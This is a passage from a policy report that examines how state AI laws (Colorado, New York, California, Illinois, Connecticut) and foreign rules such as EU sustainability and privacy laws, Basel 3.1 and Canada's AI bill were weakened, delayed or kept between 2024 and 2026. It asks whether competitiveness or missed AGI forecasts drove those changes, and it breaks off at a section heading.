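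Only 131 of those bills became law, and many state AI laws don't regulate developers at all. The state laws on frontier models are also fairly similar, and the FRONTIER Act's own sponsors call them "closely related". If California and New York require similar safety plans, one plan may satisfy both, so the burden of having two laws is fairly small. That burden could grow if more states pass their own versions, so the argument for a national standard may strengthen over time.

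Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the Utah bill, is also a leader of a national group in which state legislators try to coordinate their AI laws. He argued on the same panel that states have acted because Congress has not, and that they can test different approaches and give Congress examples to copy. He accepts that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. He said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and objected to stopping states from responding to new dangers, even temporarily.

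EPIC's director, Alan Butler, agreed that a federal law could bring consistency. He thinks Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. If the federal law is strong enough, states will have less reason to add to it, and courts can resolve direct conflicts under the ordinary rules. Companies could still face stricter rules in some states. Schruers said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that a harmonised approach is what matters. A strict national law setting minimum standards that states could exceed would test how strict a law the industry would accept in return for harmonisation, because it would make state rules more alike without weakening any of them.

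## Which state AI laws were weakened, and which survived or were added?

Two states weakened important AI laws without waiting for Congress. Colorado replaced its law on discrimination by AI before it took effect, and New York removed the strictest parts of its safety law for frontier models. In the same period, California, Illinois and Connecticut added AI laws. The state officials who wanted weaker rules talked mostly about compliance costs and losing business to other states, and rarely mentioned China.

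### What Colorado required in 2024

Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the Colorado AI Act in May 2024. It covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. The law was meant to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", which can happen when hiring software copies the prejudices in a company's past decisions.

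Developers of these systems, and the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed by Elon Musk's AI company to challenge the act, sets out the other main duties. Developers had to disclose how they tested for and reduced discrimination, and tell the state attorney general about likely cases of it. Businesses using the systems had to adopt a risk-management policy and carry out impact assessments. Each violation could cost $20,000, and only the attorney general could enforce the act.

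### Two years of delay

When Polis signed the bill, he wrote to legislators that he was worried about its effect on the industry and about a patchwork of state rules, as The Colorado Sun (2024) reported. Within weeks he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's author, Senator Robert Rodriguez, promised to revise it. Colorado companies had complained that the broad definition of AI and the disclosure duties would raise their costs and make it harder to attract investors.

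Agreeing on a revision took almost two years. In spring 2025 legislators dropped a bill that would have loosened the act. Many business groups thought the bill did too little, according to The Sum & Substance's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*. The industry group TechNet said companies still couldn't tell when AI was a "substantial factor" in a decision.

That May, Polis, Weiser and four other prominent Democrats asked the legislature to postpone the act from February 2026 to January 2027. In their letter, as quoted by xAI, they said they wanted a solution that did not drive business "away from our state". In an August special session, the legislature agreed to a shorter delay, until 30 June 2026.

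Polis appointed an 18-member working group in October. Woodruff (2026), in *New bill would narrow scope of Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law*, reports that the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had recommended such a group and that the group's meetings were not fully open to the public. The group's members came from technology companies, other businesses, labour and the law, and in March 2026 they agreed unanimously on a draft.

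### The lawsuits

xAI sued on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act violated free speech by forcing its chatbot, Grok, to express Colorado's views on race and diversity. It also claimed that the act regulated conduct outside the state, used vague terms and denied equal protection, since it allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity. In xAI's words, Colorado was putting its own politics before "the national economic and security imperative of American AI dominance".

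The Justice Department (2026) asked to join the case on 24 April, on equal protection grounds alone. In its announcement, one official attacked "woke DEI ideology" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Another said success in the AI race would depend on removing barriers to innovation.

The working group published its draft before either of them went to court, so the lawsuits did not start the rewrite, though they may have influenced the details. The final law leaves out the diversity provision the Justice Department challenged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature* (2026).

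The enforcement pause the court ordered on 27 April covers the replacement law as well as the original. Under the terms quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), Weiser may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after the ruling. If the judge still hasn't ruled in January 2027, a company that breaks the new law that month may never face a penalty for it. The pause was still in place in October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

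### What the replacement removed and kept

The new law, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, less than two weeks after it was introduced. Polis signed it on 14 May 2026.

| Subject | 2024 act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing discrimination | Developers and users of AI must take reasonable care | No such duty |
| Risk-management policies and impact assessments | Required of businesses using AI | No longer required |
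| Warning the attorney general of discrimination risks | Required | No longer required |
| Developers' information for business customers | Required, including how they tested for discrimination | Required, covering uses, types of training data and known limitations |
| Notice before a decision | Detailed information about the system and the data | A simple notice that the business is using the technology |
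| After an unfavourable decision | An explanation and a chance to correct data and appeal | An explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

Suppose hiring software gives lower scores to graduates of certain colleges, and most of those graduates are black. Under the 2024 act, the employer would have had to look for such a problem before relying on the software. Under the new law, a rejected applicant will learn that software played a part and can ask for a person to reconsider. But the applicant can correct only factual errors, not the score, and one person is unlikely to notice a pattern that affects thousands. General discrimination law still applies, but someone has to suspect discrimination before using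 it.

Some changes help consumers. The new law protects people outside Colorado who apply for jobs or services there, and it cancels contract terms that shift liability for a company's own discrimination onto others.

Rodriguez told KUNC (2026) that the replacement was "more of a notice bill". The trade group for Colorado's technology companies welcomed it. The Colorado Sun (2026) reports that a coalition of labour and consumer groups also welcomed it, calling it a good first step. Javier Mabrey, a Democratic representative, voted for the bill because he thought some regulation was better than none, but said it did "nowhere near enough".

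### Why Colorado changed its mind

The most common official reason was that compliance was difficult. This was a fair complaint, because a business that can't tell whether a law applies to it may waste money or break the law by accident. The new law addresses this by excluding ordinary tools such as spreadsheets and by defining when software "materially influences" a decision. But legislators could have clarified the definitions without dropping the duty to prevent discrimination, so they must also have wanted to reduce the burden itself.

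Competition between states was another reason, as the May 2025 letter shows. The working group wanted to ensure Colorado was "not left on an island", according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. PYMNTS describes business leaders who complained about the AI law along with paid sick leave and wage transparency rules. They worried about how attractive Colorado was to employers in general. The two-country game from earlier in the report also fits this rivalry, with Texas or Utah in place of the foreign country.

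Officials may have overestimated the danger, though, because Colorado's act, like most of the EU's, covered companies based elsewhere if they had customers in the state. xAI said in its complaint that it has no offices in Colorado.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the rewrite to wider concern about overregulation, citing Trump's attempts to override state laws and the EU's agreement to delay the AI Act. The dates suggest the EU had little influence, since the working group finished its draft in March and the EU reached its deal in May. Federal pressure could have mattered, because the House had passed its moratorium before Polis appointed the group. But fear of preemption is an unlikely motive for Polis, because his office told the Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, that a strong national policy replacing state law would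 be best.

Colorado's weaker law has not ended the dispute so far. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups object to Weiser's draft rules for the new law, partly because businesses would have so little time to prepare.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is an AI safety law in the narrow sense. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

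The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable danger that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes human control. The law also protects employees who report such risks.

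SB 53 does not require independent audits or forbid the release of a dangerous model. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) says that legislators made significant changes to SB 53 at the request of powerful AI developers. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed. According to Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, some in the industry treated SB 53 as the most any state should demand once it was law.

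### New York's RAISE Act

New York legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, then proposed to replace its text with language taken almost word for word from SB 53. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it afterwards, as New York governors can do. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

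| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, or smaller models trained to imitate one | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the most duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for such models | Revenue above $500 million |
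| Releasing a dangerous model | Not forbidden | Forbidden if it creates an "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | Not forbidden |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

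MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says legislators removed independent audits and whistleblower protections from the bill before they passed it. The text they passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no section on employee protection. The bill had therefore lost two of its sponsor's four original aims before Hochul requested any changes. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists both losses among the effects of her amendments, which appears to be wrong.

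The ban on releasing dangerous models was the biggest loss at the governor's stage. Under the amended act, a developer that finds a serious danger must describe how it manages the risk but may still release the model. The lower penalties also matter, because a $1 million fine is trivial to a company that earns billions.

Other amendments made the act stricter. Large developers must register with a new state office and help fund it, and the office can write further reporting rules. The threshold for a catastrophe fell from 100 people to 50. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the core transparency requirements as largely intact, and Senator Andrew Gounardes, the other sponsor, called the result the strongest such law in the country.

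Hochul said the original bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Gounardes accused technology companies and venture capitalists of trying to write the law. Both explanations may be true. Matching California's text makes compliance easier, but New York could have kept its higher penalties without making the law's requirements less clear.

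Foreign rivalry is a poor explanation for the new revenue threshold. Route Fifty points out that the original test, based on computing costs, would have covered more companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. A legislator who wanted to protect American firms from Chinese competitors would have kept that test.

Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) reported Hochul's demands on the day Trump signed his December order, so they were not a reaction to it either. Eight days later she signed the bill and said the federal government "doesn't care about protecting you from the harms of AI".

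### Other laws that states added or kept

Illinois went further than California and New York. Its frontier safety law, SB 315, requires annual independent audits from 2028. Without an audit, the public has to rely on a developer's own claim that it follows its safety plan.

California legislators also considered who should check AI companies. SB 813, enacted in 2026, began as a proposal for the state to approve private bodies that would certify AI models. AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, provided for AI auditors to enrol with the state.

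A trade group asked Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, but he signed it. Since October 2026 the law has required employers to say in official notices of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. Two years earlier Lamont had stopped a comprehensive AI bill by threatening a veto, as Richards recounts in a commentary for the US Chamber of Commerce.

Colorado also added a Chatbot Safety Act, which takes effect on the same day as the weakened discrimination law, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. Chatbot operators will have to estimate users' ages, protect teenagers from sexual content and emotional dependence, and have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. The legislature passed both measures in the same session, so its members were not opposed to regulating AI in general.

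Companies have also failed to get some state laws blocked in court. In Minnesota, a federal judge twice refused xAI's requests to suspend a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people. According to the ruling, quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026), xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images and had waited almost three months to sue. xAI also failed to block California's AB 2013, a law on disclosing training data, and appealed, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026).

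| Law | Subject | Change | Reason given for weakening | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act | Discrimination | Delayed, then replaced by a notice law | Compliance costs, innovation, business leaving the state | Replacement due to start in January 2027, with enforcement suspended as of October 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Severe risk | New | | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Severe risk | Release ban removed, penalties cut | Lack of specificity, alignment with California | Starts in January 2027 |
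| Illinois SB 315 | Severe risk | New | | Audits from 2028 |
| Utah frontier bill | Severe risk | Never passed | White House called it "unfixable" | Dead |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Several, including layoffs | New | | Layoff notices since October 2026 |
| California SB 813 | Outside checks on AI | New | | Enacted in 2026 |
| Colorado Chatbot Safety Act | Chatbots, mainly children's safety | New | | Starts in January 2027 |
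| Minnesota nudification ban | Fake nude images | New | | Survived two requests to block it |

### Did laws on discrimination fare worse?

Colorado's act was weakened more than any state safety law was, but it was the only comprehensive law of its kind, so nobody can say how another would have fared. Narrower discrimination rules have survived elsewhere. For example, an Illinois law that forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate took effect in January 2026.

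Colorado's act attracted more opposition because it applied to banks, hospitals, landlords, schools and employers as well as software companies, and many of these have influence with their local legislators. SB 53 places its main duties on a handful of very large developers, and a state with few such developers risks little local business by regulating them. Colorado's act also faced the Justice Department's objection to "diversity", which does not apply to safety laws.

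Whether a provision survived seems to have depended more on the type of duty it imposed than on its subject. Colorado removed the duty to prevent discrimination, and New York removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, but both states kept disclosure duties. Companies can usually comply with a disclosure rule without changing their product, which makes the rule cheaper for them and less useful to the public. Illinois's audits will test this pattern, because they are more demanding than disclosure and no company has had to undergo one yet.

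Failed AGI forecasts are unlikely to be why Colorado officials tried to weaken the state's AI act. Their efforts began in June 2024, when confident predictions of AGI were still common.

### Laws that never passed

Pressure can also stop a bill from becoming law, which isn't strictly rollback but may leave the public just as unprotected. The Utah bill that the White House opposed is one example. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, the safety bill that Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against with warnings about China. The veto is not clear evidence that the warnings worked, because Newsom's stated objection was that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

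We can learn more from bills that had enough support to pass until somebody intervened, as in Connecticut in 2024, than from a count of failed bills, because most bills fail in any year for ordinary reasons such as lack of time or poor drafting. We can also compare each bill's first version with its last. The RAISE Act, for example, had lost its audit requirement before the legislature voted.

Neither method can detect bills that legislators never wrote because they expected a veto, a lawsuit or a call from the White House. Federal threats have probably deterred some bills in this way since December 2025, but there is no reliable way to measure how many. Interviews with legislators and their staff would help, although people who gave up on an idea may remember having better reasons than they did.

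## Do laws unrelated to AGI, and AI laws in other countries, face the same pressure?

In 2025 and 2026 the EU cut its sustainability laws much more deeply than its AI Act, and it justified both cuts in the name of competitiveness. British bank regulators postponed capital rules while they waited to see what the United States would do. Nobody had defended these laws by predicting AGI, so a missed prediction can't have weakened them. If officials used the same reasons against AI laws at the same time, what happened to the AI laws can also be explained without failed AGI forecasts.

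The test has a gap. Disappointment about AGI could still add some pressure on AI laws that accountants and banks never notice.

### Sustainability reporting and supply chains

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive makes companies publish information about their effects on people and the environment. A second law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, makes large companies look for and deal with abuses such as forced labour or pollution in their own operations and among their suppliers.

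On 26 February 2025 the European Commission proposed to cut both the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD). Its *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) begins with Draghi's report on competitiveness and the costs of compliance. In April 2025 legislators adopted a "stop-the-clock" law that gave two more years to companies that had not yet started reporting, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU Institutions Agree Substance-Related Amendments to CSRD and CSDDD Under ESG Omnibus* (2026). They then spent the rest of the year deciding which of those companies would have to report at all.

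The thresholds below come from ESG Today's *EU States Give Final Approval to Omnibus Package to Cut Sustainability Reporting*. The 70% figure is from *Agreement on the CSRD/CS3D Omnibus Package*, by the law firm A&O Shearman.

| | Old law | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Companies with more than 250 employees | More than 1,000 employees | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million in revenue |
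| Companies released from reporting | | About 80% | About 90% |
| Who must check suppliers | Companies with more than 1,000 employees | No change | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in revenue |
| Companies released from checking suppliers | | None | About 70% |

The Commission usually estimated that the old reporting law would cover about 50,000 companies, so a 90% cut leaves roughly 5,000. Business Chief's *How will EU Omnibus Package Approval Impact Businesses?* says about 1,600 companies remain under the due diligence rules, which implies about 5,300 before the 70% cut. Eunews (2025) gives a similar figure of 1,500 but applies it to the reporting law, apparently by mistake.

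The companies still covered no longer have to prepare climate transition plans, and their due diligence duties start a year later, in July 2029. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) notes that legislators also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability and the requirement to review later how well the liability rules were working. Someone harmed by a company's supplier will be able to sue the company only if national law allows it.

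Late standards cannot explain these cuts. A company with 800 employees will never have to report under the new law, however good the guidance becomes, and the first group of large companies was already reporting when the Commission proposed them. The AI Act was weakened less, because its high-risk rules will start later but still apply to most of the same systems.

The law's official purpose was "to boost EU competitiveness", according to the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)*, and the Council added a reference to a "constantly changing geopolitical framework". But the 2024 elections had also moved the Parliament to the right, and Eunews credits right-wing parties, led by the European People's Party (EPP), with imposing their position on the final deal. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 December 2025 by 428 votes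 to 218, according to *Sustainability*, a notice from the German chamber of auditors (WPK).

It's hard to separate worry about economic rivals from dislike of the laws themselves. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) reports that many leaders in the EPP thought the environmental laws of von der Leyen's first term had gone too far and blamed them for letting Europe fall further behind the United States and China. Worry about China might lead a politician to dislike the laws, but the argument about falling behind would also be useful to someone who already disliked them.

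Legislators cut sustainability rules further than the Commission had asked, but they restored several AI Act duties it had wanted to drop. The competitiveness programme's effect on a law therefore depends in large part on how many legislators want to keep that law once someone reopens it.

### A dozen packages

These were two parts of a much larger programme. The Commission wants to cut companies' administrative burdens by 25% by 2030, or by 35% for small and medium-sized companies. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) counts around a dozen omnibus bills since February 2025, covering defence, energy, chemicals and agriculture as well as technology. It also cites Politico interviews in which companies and trade bodies complained that the programme was too slow and complicated.

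Some of the changes have wide support. In November 2026 the Parliament voted 575 to 46 to approve Omnibus IV, which extends relief for small companies to more than 40,000 slightly larger ones. One of its negotiators, the Bulgarian socialist Kristian Vigenin, nevertheless asked the Commission to stop proposing "one 'Omnibus' package after another", as Fakti.bg's *Vigenin* reports. He argued that constant revision makes it harder for companies to plan and invest, which is a competitiveness argument for leaving laws alone.

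### The data protection bill

The Commission published a second bill, the Digital Omnibus, alongside its AI Act amendments in November 2025. It would change the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and rules on cookies and cyberattacks. The European Commission's *Digital Package* again cites Draghi and says the aim is to "boost tech competitiveness" and save businesses money.

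The most disputed change concerns data in which names have been replaced with codes. Suppose a hospital does this to its patients' records and sends them to a software company, but keeps the list linking the codes to the names. Under the Commission's proposal, the records would not count as personal data for the software company if it had no realistic way to identify the patients. The hospital would still have to follow the GDPR. The Commission said it was only writing a recent court judgment into the law. The EU's data protection authorities replied that the proposal went well beyond the judgment.

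The bill is not law. On 21 October 2026, member states agreed their position, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The table draws on accounts of that position in White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* and the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026).

| Subject | Commission's proposal | Council's position |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of personal data | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new article on coded data |
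| Use of personal data to build and run AI | Allowed as a "legitimate interest", with safeguards | Allowed, with clarifications and added safeguards for sensitive data |
| Reporting a data breach to the authorities | Only if it is likely to put people at high risk | The same, within 96 hours |
| Cookies | Central privacy settings, for instance in the browser | No central settings, but more cookies that need no consent |
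| Reporting cyber incidents | One EU portal | One portal in each country |

Negotiations can't begin until the Parliament has a position. It still had none on 24 November, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Agreement may be difficult, since the privacy parts of the bill drew over 1,000 proposed amendments, which the campaign group noyb analysed for its *Ranking*.

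It is unclear how much European companies would gain. The Jacques Delors Centre argues that looser rules could strengthen the foreign companies that already dominate digital markets, since they have the most data and money to take advantage of the changes. It also points out that the Commission's estimate of €5 billion in savings by 2029 leaves out the costs of the changes. A privilege that helps Google and Meta at least as much as their European rivals is poorly suited to helping Europe catch up with America. Lobbying, or a general preference for fewer rules, therefore explains some of the bill better than rivalry does.

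The bill is also more closely tied to AI than the sustainability cuts are, because the Commission wants to free up data for training AI models. But that motive comes from optimism about AI, and someone who thought AI was overrated would have less reason to weaken privacy for it.

### How the GDPR has held up

A year after the Commission proposed to weaken it, the GDPR still applies in full. Member states came out against the proposed narrower definition of personal data in February 2026. They still opposed it in October, even though the Irish minister who announced their position promised it would "boost competitiveness and innovation".

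noyb denies that this was a victory for privacy. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports its view that, under the Council's text, coded identifiers such as tracking numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR. Lewis Silkin reads the new article as restating what the EU's highest court has already decided, namely that the same data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. If that is right, the article changes little. Even so, the permission to use personal data for AI would be a real loss of protection if it became law.

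The Council was also more careful than the Commission about people's right to see the data that companies hold on them. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, from the German news site Netzpolitik, describes a trade union institute's study in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec applied the Commission's text to four past workplace cases. In one, Uber drivers had used the right to find out how the company's software made decisions about them, and a Dutch court upheld their claims in 2023. Under the Commission's text, Uber could have replied that the drivers wanted evidence for a dispute, not data protection. The Council would let a company refuse requests as excessive if it can show that the person had an "abusive intention", such as sending many identical requests only to cause harm. Uber probably couldn't have refused the drivers on that ground, since they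 were looking for evidence.

The GDPR had advantages over the AI Act's high-risk rules. It has applied since 2018, so most companies have already paid to comply with it, and experienced authorities in every country defend it. Data protection is also a right under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, so the courts could strike down changes that go too far. Legislators were also under less time pressure to amend the GDPR. They had to amend the AI Act before its old deadline of 2 August 2026, but nothing happens to the GDPR if they take another year.

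### Banks wait for Washington

Banks must fund part of their lending and trading with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel 3.1 is the final part of Basel III, the international reforms that followed the 2008 financial crisis. It makes banks measure their risks in more similar ways, so regulators can compare how much capital they hold.

In September 2024 Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, delayed the start of these rules by six months to January 2026. On 17 January 2025, three days before Trump took office, it added another year. The Bank of England said it wanted "greater clarity to emerge about plans for its implementation in the United States" and had taken "competitiveness and growth considerations" into account.

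An example with invented numbers shows why American rules matter to a British regulator. Suppose the new rules raise the capital a London bank needs for a set of trades from £8 million to £10 million, and its shareholders expect a 10% return. The bank then has to earn up to £200,000 more a year from the same trades. If New York banks don't face the same increase, they can offer customers a better price.

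The EU had applied most of the Basel package since January 2025 but kept postponing the part on trading. GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation* reports that the EU delayed those rules until January 2027 "for similar reasons" to the British. The Bank of England later postponed its rules for banks that use internal models to calculate their trading risks, this time until January 2028. Regulation Tomorrow's *Implementation of Basel 3.1* (2026) confirms that the rest of the package will start in Britain in January 2027.

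Besides rivalry, pressure to promote growth influenced the Bank of England's decision to delay Basel III. White and Tabahriti, reporting for Reuters, mention the Labour government's calls for regulators to become less cautious and help the financial sector grow. Central Banking's *Bank of England delays Basel III implementation until 2027* likewise describes the regulator as bowing to that pressure. But the pressure for growth alone doesn't explain why the Bank waited for the United States in particular.

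In the simplest version of the two-country game described earlier, each country gains by relaxing its rule whatever the other does, so it has no need to wait and see what the other will do. A regulator that does wait probably prefers to keep its rule if its rival does the same. The Bank of England also kept January 2030 as the date for full implementation by shortening the transition periods, so its delay reduced protection less than the later start date suggests.

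### South Korea, Britain and Canada

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care and lending. Developers of the largest models have to assess and reduce their risks. But the science ministry decided not to impose fines for at least the first year.

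That is a mild form of non-enforcement, because the highest fine is only 30 million won (about $20,000). The main cause was timing. The ministry was still settling the detailed rules in the last months before the law took effect, and it said companies needed time to prepare. Rivalry probably made the ministry more sympathetic, since the government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers and start-ups had complained about the cost of complying. The change of government explains little. President Lee Jae-myung took office in June 2025, after the law had passed, but his party already had a majority in the Assembly that passed it.

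In Britain, Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, the government repeated the promise more cautiously in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for Parliament, but it has still not introduced a frontier AI bill. Such a bill would be an AI safety law in the narrow sense, so this case is more relevant to the worry about AGI than a banking rule is.

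In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration, and feared regulation would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Later that year ministers were considering a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which was another reason for delay. Labour both made the promise and failed to keep it, so a change of government in London was not the cause. The change in Washington seems to have mattered more. The Guardian relied on unnamed sources, but its account fits what the Bank of England had said publicly about banks a month before the report.

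Canada's AI bill lapsed for a reason unrelated to AI. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger bill called C-27, would have regulated "high-impact" AI systems. The government introduced it in June 2022, and it was still in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation and suspended Parliament. Under Canadian procedure, that ended every unfinished government bill. The bill was already in trouble, with critics complaining that it was vague and that the government had consulted too few people, so it might have failed anyway.

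The bill lapsed because of the parliamentary calendar, but concern for economic growth helped to keep it from returning. Mark Carney, who belongs to the same party as Trudeau but had different priorities, led the government that appointed Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon. In June 2025, Solomon said that the country should put less emphasis on warnings and regulation and more on making sure the economy benefited from AI. He also said that the government would not simply bring the old bill back.

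### Rivalry or a shared political mood?

These cases are not a random sample. Anyone who looks for laws that governments weakened in the name of competitiveness will find some, and laws left unchanged rarely make the news. The two EU omnibuses are also weaker evidence than two independent cases would be, because they come from the same Commission and the same programme.

A shared political mood could explain much of the pattern. Growth in Europe, Britain and Canada had been slow, companies had complained about paperwork for years, and voters in several countries had moved to the right. Politicians might cut rules for these reasons even with no foreign competitor in mind. But the fear of falling behind is part of that mood, so the mood would probably be weaker without rivalry.

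A better test would take every major law the EU adopted between, say, 2019 and 2024, and measure how much each exposes European firms to foreign competition. If rivalry is the cause, the laws that expose firms the most should have been weakened the most. If the mood is the cause, exposure should make little difference, and the laws with the fewest defenders should have been weakened the most.

The Basel delays are the strongest evidence for rivalry, because the Bank of England said it was waiting to see how the United States would implement the Basel rules. They also suggest that this pressure can come from an ally, since Britain and the EU were worried about losing business to the United States, their closest ally. American banks could take customers from London banks whether or not the United States won a race to AGI.

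## Have missed AGI forecasts weakened any AI law so far?

There is no clear case yet of a government weakening an AI law because an AGI forecast failed. The official texts behind the main decisions don't mention AGI. But the dates given in most of the prominent forecasts haven't passed, so this is only weak evidence about what will happen when they do.

### The hypothesis at its strongest

Suppose legislators pass a safety law partly because respected researchers tell them that AGI is two or three years away, and AGI doesn't appear in that time. Legislators stop listening to the researchers, even about dangers that don't depend on when AGI arrives. When companies next ask for lighter rules, few politicians think the law is worth defending.

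After GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025, Transformer predicted that policymakers would "no doubt pick up on" the story of an AI slowdown, and that preparing for transformative AI would seem less urgent.

Missed AGI forecasts could weaken a law without anyone citing them, because fewer people might defend the law when someone reopens it. People who stay silent leave no written evidence. Missed forecasts and rivalry can also work together. In the two-country game from earlier in the report, a fall in the fear of AGI could lead both countries to relax a rule, but only because rivalry already gave them a reason to.

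If failed forecasts had begun to weaken AI laws, politicians would quote them at least occasionally. Laws on the most capable models would also do worse than laws on hiring software, and worse after August 2025 than before.

### What the official texts mention

The table shows how often certain words and subjects appear in four official texts: the recitals of the EU's 2026 regulation (as reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), Trump's order of December 2025, the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), which rejected a California safety bill.

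| | EU recitals | Trump's order | White House framework | Newsom's veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A date for a future AI breakthrough, or a failed prediction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A foreign rival, by name | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Race", "adversaries", "supremacy", "dominance" or "competitiveness" | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| "Burden", "onerous", "cumbersome" or "cost" | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

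This hand count includes headings and related forms such as "burdensome". It leaves out words used in another sense, such as "energy dominance" and electricity costs in the framework, the cost of printing Trump's order, and Newsom's remark that "we race to regulate" AI. The recitals are much longer than the other texts, so comparing the numbers within a column makes more sense than comparing them across a row.

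Word counts can't reveal motives, and officials may leave out an argument they use elsewhere. The word "race" never appears in the framework, but in a statement issued with it, quoted by GovCIO Media, the White House promised a policy that "enables us to win the AI race". An official who thought the AGI forecasts had failed might also prefer to write about paperwork instead of mentioning them.

Still, these texts don't seem to reflect disappointment with AI. In the order, as published in the Federal Register, Trump describes the present as "the earliest days of this technological revolution". The White House wants national security agencies to have enough expertise to understand the most capable models. It also gives national security as a reason to stop states from regulating AI development. In the EU's recital 10, legislators cite technological developments since 2024, but to justify the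 new bans on sexual deepfakes.

Sriram Krishnan, the White House adviser who called the idea of imminent AGI harmful, seems to believe that AI is revolutionary and that AGI is still far away. Someone with those views would want to cut AI rules because AI is valuable, and would have wanted to cut them before any forecast failed.

### What senators said about the moratorium

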